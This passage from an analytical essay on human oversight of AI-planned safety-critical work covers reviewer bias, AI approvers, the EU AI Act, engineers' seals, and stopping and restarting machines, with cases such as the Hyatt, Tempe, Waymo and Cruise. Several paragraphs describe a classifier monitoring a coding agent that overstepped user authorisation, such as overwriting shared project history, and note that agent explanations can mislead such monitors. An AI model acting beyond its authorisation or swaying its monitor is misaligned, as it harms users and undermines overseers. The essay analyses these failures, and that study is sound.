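The covariance is positive when the planner and the reviewer tend to fail on the same jobs. A firm can detect this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the planner's errors by the miss rate on planted errors. If the reviewer misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the planner's, the ratio is 3, and an average of 2.4 of the planner's 8 weekly errors get through instead of 0.8. Reading the planner's argument before judging the plan could raise the ratio, since the reviewer may adopt its assumptions. Ghanem proposes testing this by varying whether reviewers record their own judgement before or after seeing the plan.

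Requiring a written justification for each approval may be a weak safeguard. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants in the trial with analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Reasons recorded before the engineer sees the plan would be better evidence of independent thought.

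Reviewers may also make better decisions without seeing the AI's explanation of its actions. Anthropic hides the coding agent's explanations from its classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That test involved a model and not people, but it would be easy to try hiding the planner's justification until the engineer has checked the numbers.

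### Whether an AI could be the approver

If people approve this badly, an AI might do it better. The argument against letting it runs as follows:

1. Approving dangerous work means accepting the remaining risk on behalf of the people exposed to it.
2. Whoever accepts that risk must be able to answer for it.
3. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
4. A person cannot answer for a release that an AI decided.
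5. Therefore a person must approve each release.

The first premise holds for a new repair on a pressure vessel, where someone has to judge whether the requirements suit the case. It is weaker for the four-hundredth identical weld, because someone already accepted the risk when they approved the procedure. The second is a moral claim that also has practical value, because people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to take care over it. The third is true under current law, which, as Ghanem notes, holds a person or an organisation responsible for an AI system. A legislature could change the law to hold the system itself responsible, but the system would still have nothing to lose.

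The fourth premise is the weakest, because a person can answer for a release without having inspected it, just as someone who approves a robot's operating envelope answers for what the robot does inside it. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a person must answer for every release and have real authority over the arrangement that produced it. How the law divides liability between that person, the employer and the supplier is a separate matter.

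AI models' errors overlap, which is also a practical argument against AI approvers. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions shared many failures, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so diversity helped even though the errors were not independent.

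The strongest objection to requiring human approval is that people may leave more errors than a classifier would. If the rates from Anthropic's test applied to the weld plans, people would leave 6.9 of the 8 weekly errors and the classifier 0.9, so insisting on human approval would mean accepting six more bad plans a week. A human check can even add errors. Reviewers who catch 30% of the 8 errors remove 2.4, but if their mistaken corrections spoil just 1% of the 392 sound plans, they add 3.9, and the firm would be safer with no review.

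Canale argues that organisations need decisions, evidence and accountable authority, but do not need people to carry out every review. In a test with 300 invented company projects, three AI models passed between 74% and 95% of individual reviews. Even the best model completed only 77% of projects without a failure at any stage. A rule engine that received the same rules and facts passed all 1,700 reviews. Where the facts are already structured and the rules are settled, a rule engine may be a better reviewer than a person or a language model.

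The objection is a good reason to let machines check and block actions, and to stop asking people for approvals they cannot give properly. It is less persuasive about who should hold the right to approve. In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It was weakest at judging whether an action was authorised, which is the question approval settles. For example, a request to tidy up some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

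An approver's catch rate can also be measured only where people agree on the right answers. They may not agree on whether the preheat rule suits an unusual steel, or whether the people near the vessel should bear the remaining risk. A competent person should approve those decisions, with a machine's objections available and enough time to consider them. For routine plans, a machine can decide whether each one falls within limits that a person has approved. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this advice is sound only if they review more carefully than the people in Anthropic's own test did.

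### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives oversight duties to both the provider and the deployer of a system it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, disregarding or overriding that output and stopping the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer who substantially modifies a system or turns it to a high-risk use also takes on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

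Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. The Act comes closest for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 14 for oversimplifying human involvement by not distinguishing between someone who can only stop a system and someone who helps make the decision.

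These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as running electricity and water supplies | 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| Systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts | August 2028 |

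The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. The amendments did not change the human oversight duties for Annex III systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly bought time.

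A planner that only drafts weld plans for a workshop may belong to neither group, in which case the firm would have no oversight duties under these articles. Even where the articles apply, they omit some of what a real approval needs. They mention competence and authority but set no minimum time for a review. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a vessel cracks after two years, the logs may be gone, and even if they survive, they might not show which version of the plan the engineer approved.

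## Responsibility for an approved decision

If the repaired vessel cracks after two years, investigators will ask who was responsible. They may mean any of five things, and the answers may point to different people:

| Meaning | On the weld | Whether a machine can have it under present law |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The controller admitted the weld because its sensor sat beside the heater | Yes |
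| Having a duty | The engineer had to check the plan before releasing it | No; a machine can do the checking, but a person or company has the duty |
| Being answerable | The engineer has to explain the release and help to put things right | No; its logs can only help someone else to explain |
| Being blameworthy | The engineer doubted the reading and signed anyway | No, although philosophers disagree about future machines |
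| Being legally liable | The employer pays compensation, or the engineer loses a licence | No |

An employer may be liable for a welder's mistake without being to blame for it, if no manager could have prevented it. An engineer who signs a bad plan may deserve blame even if nobody uses the plan and it causes no harm.

Raybon (2025), the director of Florida's engineering board, writes in *Regulation in the AI Era* that only a licensed engineer can take responsibility for engineering work in that state. The trade magazine AWCI Construction Dimensions (2026) lists owners, contractors, manufacturers and software suppliers, but not the machine itself, as possible defendants when AI or a robot fails on a building site.

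### The engineer's seal

Each US state licenses its own engineers, who mark their plans with a personal seal. Engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and direct the people who make them, and looking over someone else's finished drawings is not enough.

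North Carolina requires the engineer to have authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, and to be able to answer questions about the decisions behind it. Until May 2024, the state allowed responsible charge only over employees, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed*.

According to the state's appeals court in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), Missouri law made it a crime for engineers to seal plans they had neither prepared nor personally supervised. An engineer who sealed any one document was responsible for the whole engineering project unless they attached a signed statement disclaiming responsibility for the rest.

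Many engineers never need a seal. Missouri exempted manufacturers' full-time employees who worked on their employer's own products, so a welding engineer in a vessel factory might not have needed one. The seal system is still a well-developed example of naming, before anything goes wrong, the person who will answer for a design.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The fourth-floor walkway had hung directly above the second-floor one. Federal investigators concluded that the walkways most probably fell because the connections between their beams and the supporting steel rods were too weak (summarised in NIST's *Hyatt Regency Hotel Walkway Collapse, Missouri, 1981*, 2011).

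In the original design, six long rods ran from the roof through both walkways, and each walkway rested on the rods separately. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor walkway.

The total weight on the upper rods stayed the same, which may be why the change looked harmless. But the fourth-floor connections now carried both walkways instead of one. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's legs, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much. The original connections had only 60% of the strength the building code required, and the change reduced that to 31%.

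Several people could have caught the error:

- Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, meant the fabricator to design the connections, but his drawings left out the loads and looked like a finished design. The fabricator took them for one.
- Duncan approved the change by telephone without doing the necessary calculations. Hoke (2007), a lawyer for ASCE, the civil engineers' society, reports that the written request that should have followed never came.
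- Havens passed the detailed shop drawings to an outside firm, whose detailer assumed that somebody had already designed the connection.
- A technician at the engineers' firm checked sizes and materials, and asked Duncan about the change to two rods. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".
- Part of the lobby roof fell during construction, and the owner paid the engineers to recheck all the steel there. They reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but had checked only the roof.

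Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his seal on the structural drawings. He and Duncan both approved the shop drawings, which nobody had checked against the building code.

### The rulings against the engineers

After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both men grossly negligent, which it defined as showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The licensing board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. In 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations but overturned one finding of misconduct against Gillum, about the recheck, because the board had not charged him with it.

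Duncan and Gillum argued that one of their errors, specifying ordinary steel for the rods, had not caused the collapse, since the rods held. The court held that they had breached their duty when the unsafe design went into the building, and that the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. The two also argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court held that custom could not override the statute.

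In his defence, Gillum argued that he could not accept responsibility for the fabricator's staff because he had no authority over them. His argument is close to the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, but it does not excuse him, because he could reject the staff's drawings and his firm's contract required it to review them. He could also have attached a disclaimer.

Gillum had a stronger argument about time. Hoke reports that Gillum oversaw about ten engineers with six or seven projects each, and nobody could check every calculation on 60 to 70 projects. But Gillum ran the firm, so he had some control over the workload and could have made sure that somebody checked the connections on which lives depended.

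ASCE judged the same conduct differently. Its ethics committee wanted to expel Gillum, but its board found him "vicariously responsible" and not grossly negligent, and suspended him for three years. Both bodies held him responsible for the design but disagreed about how much he was to blame.

The firm's loss of its certificate shows that the law can already discipline something that is not human. But a company, unlike an AI planner, has a reputation and a right to trade, and it acts through people who care about losing them.

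### Sealing work that an AI drafted

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea of responsible charge to AI in Case 24-02. An experienced environmental engineer used one AI tool to draft a report on a contaminant and a second, unfamiliar tool to draft plans for groundwater equipment. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

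The board found that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge. It accepted how the engineer checked the report, but objected to the missing citations and to putting the client's information into an open AI tool without permission. The opinion is less clear on disclosure. The board concluded that engineers need not tell clients they used AI unless the contract or some other rule requires it, but wrote in its discussion that AI's contribution in this case warranted disclosure.

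The client's discoveries made the case easy to judge, but the engineer would have failed NSPE's definition even if the plans had been correct, just as Duncan and Gillum would have broken Missouri's law without a collapse. A harder case is an engineer who carefully reviews a finished AI design but had no earlier part in it. Under a literal reading, this engineer fails the definition too. For the weld, the engineer would therefore have to set the constraints before the planner starts, not just review the finished plan.

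The state boards agree that the signer remains fully responsible, but they differ on what the signer must do. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) treats AI as one more software tool. Engineers must review its output and stay within their own competence, and the board saw no need for a new rule. North Carolina's board requires much more in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must verify the input data, keep detailed records, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

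An engineer could probably meet that last condition for a design like the floating turbine foundation if it means repeating the calculations with established software, but hardly anyone could if it means arriving at the same design without AI. North Carolina's guidelines also fit poorly with approving an envelope in advance. An engineer might seal the envelope's limits, but if they inspect only one plan in ten, they have not supervised the rest.

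The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the state boards belong, adopted a position on AI in 2025, calling for independent checks before anyone uses an AI output and for a record of methods, data sources and assumptions. Idaho's board sent the position to its engineers in January 2026, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and noted that it was not yet state law. In June, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, warned investigators in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) to expect inconsistent guidance for now. Cornett suggested that firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence before using it on anything that an engineer will seal.

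### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

All these rules assume that someone can fairly answer for what an AI produces. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this may be false for learning machines. It is fair to blame a maker or operator only for what they could foresee and control. But a learning system acts on patterns it drew from data, which nobody wrote down and nobody can fully predict. When it does harm, there may be no one it is fair to blame, a problem Matthias called the responsibility gap.

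The responsibility gap is smaller than it seems, because people can foresee that a system will sometimes go wrong even if they can't foresee how. A manager who lets an unpredictable planner control a welding torch with no guard has made a bad choice, even if nobody could have predicted which weld would fail. When everyone took reasonable care and harm still happened, the law can order someone to pay compensation, but blaming someone would be unfair.

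In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Htin also calls such a person a "liability sponge" in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

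The same accident can justify both Matthias's fear that nobody could fairly be blamed and Elish's fear that people would blame somebody anyway. The harder it is to trace a fault through a company and its software, the more tempting it is to blame the person at the controls.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

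The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to ISHN, a safety magazine. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, or 17.4 metres per second. If the car had held that speed, it would have been almost 100 metres away when the system detected her, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 22 metres. The system failed to classify her correctly, and did not stop the car or alert Vasquez. Automotive Fleet reports that the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking were off while the automated system drove. Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact.

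The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

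Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)).

The Uber crash in Tempe is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Nobody could have known that the software would misjudge this pedestrian on this road, but the car was being tested because its software was still unreliable. People at Uber could foresee that it would eventually misjudge someone, and that a bored operator might not be watching when it did. They also controlled the emergency braking and how closely they supervised operators.

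Vasquez's case fits the moral crumple zone better, but only in part. She was not helpless, because she could have put the phone away. Htin attributes her distraction to the way attention fades during passive monitoring. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because she had been driving for only about 19 minutes and was distracted throughout the trip, although complacency can also build up over many earlier trips. She was partly to blame, but the consequences were unfair, because she received a felony conviction while the company that had designed her job reached a civil settlement. Visual Expert, a human factors site, similarly criticizes the NTSB for naming the operator's lapse as the probable cause while accepting that people monitor automation badly.

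At the Hyatt, the heaviest penalties fell on the project engineer and the head of the firm, not on the technician who compared the sizes. Missouri law already made whoever sealed the drawings responsible for them. In Tempe, the operator's failure was easy to see on the night of the crash, while the company's earlier decisions about braking and supervision were less visible. The NTSB later told the federal road safety regulator that tests of automated cars on public roads needed risk management requirements. One such requirement could be that a named engineer must sign for the decision to switch off the factory braking.

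### Whether naming someone makes work safer

The Hyatt walkway collapse killed 114 people even though a named engineer, Gillum, had sealed the drawings and the law on his responsibility was strict. His name on the drawings may even have reassured people later in the process that somebody had done the calculations.

Naming who is responsible can still help if it settles who will do a particular task. Rechtien (2014) points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that either the engineer or the fabricator could have designed the connection, but neither did because the drawings were ambiguous. In 1985, the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy that made the engineer of record responsible for the design of all steel structures, including their connections (ASCE, 2011). The policy removes one ambiguity, though it doesn't by itself show how many failures it has prevented. AI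 drafts are likely to bring that ambiguity back because they look finished whether or not anyone has done the engineering.

The threat of discipline should also make signers more careful, but its strength is hard to judge. In the year to June 2025, Florida's board renewed 41,603 engineering licences, processed 192 complaints about engineering practice, suspended two licences and revoked none. Penalties may be rare because very few engineers deserve to lose their licences, or because the board catches very few of those who do.

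Blame can also reduce safety. Duncan and Gillum's firm had an internal rule that required a detailed check of connections like the one that failed, and the court counted the neglected rule against them. Rechtien concludes that having a policy and not following it may be worse than having none. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a firm to write fewer safety rules. An engineer who expects to lose a licence also has a reason not to report a near miss.

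Employers should name the person responsible for a specific task before work starts, and give that person the time and authority to do it. Naming someone only so that there is a person to sue will not prevent harm. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) holds that those who design or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE has separately proposed giving a named person the authority to reject an AI project's methods.

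### More liability for makers and operators

The economic case for this rests on who can prevent the harm most cheaply. American courts often judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting in a given year, and a burst would cost €50 million. The expected loss, P × L, is €5,000 a year. An automatic block linked to a second thermometer would prevent the burst for €3,000 a year, so leaving it out would be negligent. Having engineers recheck all 400 plans each week would take 133 hours at €60 an hour, or about €400,000 a year. On these figures, a court should fault the firm that left out the block, not the engineer who failed to recheck every plan.

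The formula is harder to apply when nobody knows P, as with a new AI system. Htin would therefore require firms to report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Deployers would also have to design the human's role around what people can actually do, and train operators for the system's failures. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer was negligent unless the developer showed it had followed a recognised standard. Htin notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive already contains a related presumption, which helps victims who cannot show how a complex AI system caused their injury.

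The weakness is that following a standard could mean only having a good checking procedure on paper, which the Hyatt engineers had. A developer should have to prove that it carried out the checks.

Strict liability would go further and make even a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Htin prefers negligence, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation, especially by open-source developers, and is poorly suited to products that keep changing after sale. These concerns are fair for software in general but carry less weight for a machine that can kill a bystander, who did not choose the planner and earns nothing from it. Strict liability would also compensate victims in the cases that worried Matthias, without blaming anyone who was not at fault.

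Contracts, however, now tend to shift the cost to the buyer. AWCI Construction Dimensions warns that software suppliers often limit their liability to the subscription fee and refuse to guarantee that a system is fit for safety-critical work. If the planner costs €20,000 a year and a cracked vessel causes a loss of €5 million, the workshop could recover 0.4% of it from the supplier. The workshop would bear the rest, shielding the supplier much as an operator can shield an employer. An injured worker may still be able to sue the supplier directly, but will need evidence of what the planner recommended and whether anyone overrode it. The supplier often holds the logs that would show this and may not keep them unless the contract requires it, so the workshop has to agree terms for keeping and accessing them before it buys the planner.

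## Stopping and restarting

A stop interrupts work or motion but, unlike a waiver, leaves every requirement in force. When the controller blocks the arm at 92 °C, the steel still has to reach 100 °C, and the weld can go ahead later. A mistaken stop therefore usually causes only a delay, so a firm can let many people and machines stop the work. Some machines, however, are more dangerous stopped than running. Resuming work also needs tighter control than stopping it, because a restart can bring the hazard back.

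### Kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

| Category | What the machine does | On the welding robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its motors immediately | Brakes clamp the joints, but the arm may leave its path before they hold |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | The arm slows along its path, and the motors then switch off |
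| 2 | Comes to a controlled halt and keeps its power | The arm holds still, ready to continue |

A category 0 stop works even if the control software has failed. The other two are gentler on the machine but need working controls. After a category 2 stop, a fault could also set the arm moving while someone is standing beside it. ISO 10218, the industrial robot safety standard revised in 2025, deals with this through a function called monitored standstill. The robot keeps its power, but a safety system cuts it if it detects any movement.

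Standards also separate stops by purpose. An emergency stop, usually a red button, is for dangers that the other safeguards have failed to prevent. ISO 13850 requires it to be available at all times, to need only one human action and to override the machine's other functions. It must be category 0 or 1. Releasing the button may make a restart possible but must not cause one.

A protective stop keeps people safe during ordinary operation, often without anyone pressing a button. For example, a robot halts when someone opens the gate to its cell. This may happen many times a shift, and the standards allow some protective stops to reset automatically once the cause is gone.

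### Who may stop the work

A stop is a precaution, so the comparison in the Learned Hand formula applies to it too. If a stop costs C, a missed hazard costs L, and p is the probability that the hazard is real, stopping is the better choice when

p > C / L

If stopping the weld costs €5,000 in lost time and a cracked vessel costs €5 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a crack exceeds 0.1%. If the vessel could kill someone, the threshold is lower still. Nobody on the shop floor can estimate such a small probability, but they don't need to, because almost any specific reason for doubt, such as a reading of 92 °C, raises the chance of a real problem above 0.1%.

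Stopping also takes less skill than approving. An apprentice who smells burning may not know what is wrong, but can still press the button. So the rule that authority should not exceed ability allows the apprentice to stop the weld, though not to approve the plan. It also allows the AI planner to stop the weld, since a mistaken stop costs only €5,000.

The threshold changes if stopping can itself do harm. Call the expected harm H:

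p > (C + H) / L

If H is €1 million, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 20.1%. An expected harm of that size could come from a one-in-five chance that the stop causes another €5 million accident. Both formulas assume that a stop prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the thresholds double.

The harm from stopping also affects how many people should have the right to stop. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 jobs contain a real hazard. Each person who is watching notices half of the hazards, independently of the others, and wrongly stops 1% of the sound jobs. Per 1,000 jobs, this gives:

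| Who may stop | Hazards missed | Stops | Total cost if H is zero | Total cost if H is €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | 15 | €25.1 million | €40.0 million |
| Any of five people | 0.3 | 58 | €1.9 million | €60.1 million |

Letting five people stop the work cuts the total cost by more than 90% if a stop only causes delay, but raises it by half if each stop carries an expected harm of €1 million. Real colleagues tend to notice and overlook the same things, so the true benefit would be smaller. False stops may also cost more than the table shows, because people who see many of them may no longer take stops seriously.

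### Machines that are unsafe when stopped

A robot arm bolted to the floor has brakes that hold it when the power goes off. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres, possibly including the person who pressed the stop button.

In a category 1 stop, a robot that needs active control to stay upright could crouch or sit before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, it could stand still and keep balancing. Both stops need working motors and software, but a fault in either may be the reason for stopping. ISO has been developing a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. Until they can lower themselves safely, keeping people out of falling range improves safety more than adding stop buttons.

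In other systems, one function has to stop while another continues. A nuclear reactor, for example, is safe after a shutdown only if its cooling keeps running, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. This heat is at first about 6% of full power. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts, and about 15 megawatts remain a day later. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The tsunami that followed disabled most of the power supply for cooling, and all three reactor cores melted.

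Stopping the weld raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the controller switches off both the torch and the heater halfway through the job, the steel may cool quickly and crack, which the preheat was meant to prevent. The controller should therefore stop the arm and torch but leave the heater on. The person who designs the stop has to work this out in advance, because the apprentice at the button won't have time.

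### A fleet that stopped at dark traffic lights

Hundreds of cars stopping at junctions at once can block a city, even though a single stopped car causes little disruption. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage produced so many of these requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

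City officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

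Automated cars generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). That is sensible for one car on an ordinary day. If waiting costs €50 and a collision would cost €5 million, a 0.001% chance of a collision is enough to justify waiting. But if many cars are blocking the streets during an outage, and each wait costs €5,000 because it holds up ambulances and buses, the threshold rises to 0.1%. A car that still uses the ordinary threshold will then stop far too readily.

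Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so they would cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect raises the threshold. It points out that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This does not show that the confirmations were unnecessary, because staff may have confirmed some of those crossings, and the cars that crossed without asking presumably faced easier ones.

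The company also had few people to answer requests from its cars. It told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One operator for every 43 cars may be plenty when requests arrive at different times, but in an outage they arrive together. If 700 cars sent requests at once and each took a minute to answer, the last car would wait ten minutes for its answer.

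Emergency services had trouble getting the cars moved. During the outage, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services. Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi operators to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds, but that person may still be unable to move the car. Patrick Rabbitt of the city's fire department told the hearing that remote operators sometimes could not, and firefighters then had to move the cars themselves.

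Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). A firefighter who has the right to move a car can't exercise it without a working means of doing so.

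During the December outage, Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This is the fleet equivalent of a controlled stop, and a car parked at the kerb blocks far less traffic than one halted in a junction. It is difficult to do this early enough. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company again paused its service there only after several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Each car can judge its own junction, but somebody needs the authority to withdraw the whole fleet and a clear rule for when to use it.

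### Withdrawing permission in mid-movement

The best way to stop a machine can depend on what it is doing. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator that digs up soil, swings round and dumps it at an approved site. They tested what happened when the operator closed the site at ten different times, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds into the movement, under four sets of digging conditions.

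The study compared three arrangements. In one, the system checked for permission only before the movement began. In the other two, it checked every hundredth of a second and stopped the excavator once it no longer had permission. One of these immediately froze the excavator's target position. The other calculated a smooth stop and curled the bucket back to keep the soil in.

| Arrangement | Most soil dumped in the closed site | Peak load on the swing drive, as a share of its limit | Swing back after stopping | Time to settle |
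|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check after the start | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

The first column covers every closure time, and the others cover only stops made while the loaded excavator was still swinging. With no check after the start, the excavator dumped the whole load. With either kind of stop, it dumped nothing if the operator closed the site before dumping began. Once dumping had started, some soil always reached the ground, partly because it was already falling.

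Freezing kept slightly more soil in the bucket, but it was a poor way to stop a swinging machine that carried more than a tonne of soil. The drive reached its limit and the excavator swung back by almost 25°, so it could hit someone who thought it had stopped. The planned stop avoided this, but the excavator turned through up to 33° before it came to rest, which would still endanger anyone inside that arc. A designer might use a planned stop during the swing and a freeze during dumping, though the researchers did not test this combination.

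The results come from a simulation that paused the excavator while the computer calculated each planned stop. The calculation typically took 142 milliseconds, during which a real excavator would keep moving. The simulation therefore shows how the planned stop performs once it begins, but not how much soil a real machine would spill during the calculation.

When the site reopened, the system generated a new movement from where the excavator had stopped, instead of continuing the old one, and the excavator needed new permission before it could move. All 96 runs in which the system had been checking permission ended with an authorised dump. The same restart rule is sound for other machines, because the earlier permission covered a movement from a different position, under conditions that may have changed.

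### The robotaxi that moved again

In a 2023 accident, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did its most avoidable harm after it had stopped. On the evening of 2 October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses investigators' reports to reconstruct what followed. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

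About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, then detected that its wheels were slipping and stopped. If it had not detected the slipping, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it began pulling the car over out of traffic, a move meant to make the scene safer. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car had already come to a stable stop, and it caused further injury by moving again.

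The threshold for stopping can be reversed to judge a restart. Suppose waiting in the lane for a minute costs €100 in delays, and moving with a person under the car causes €5 million of harm. The car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The car had braked because it treated the object in front of it as a possible person, so it had no grounds for being that sure nobody was there.

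Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software in 950 vehicles. The company changed how the software responded to collisions and reported that, with the new version, the car would have stayed where it was. The change addresses this kind of collision, but the software could still misjudge another. Koopman recommends a broader rule, that after a detected collision the car should briefly wait for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

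Waiting can also cause problems, because a stationary car can block traffic. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly. Waymo's backlog arose when too many cars were waiting for human confirmation. But collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights in a power cut, so a company could require human permission after every collision without overwhelming its staff.

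### Trucks that restarted by themselves

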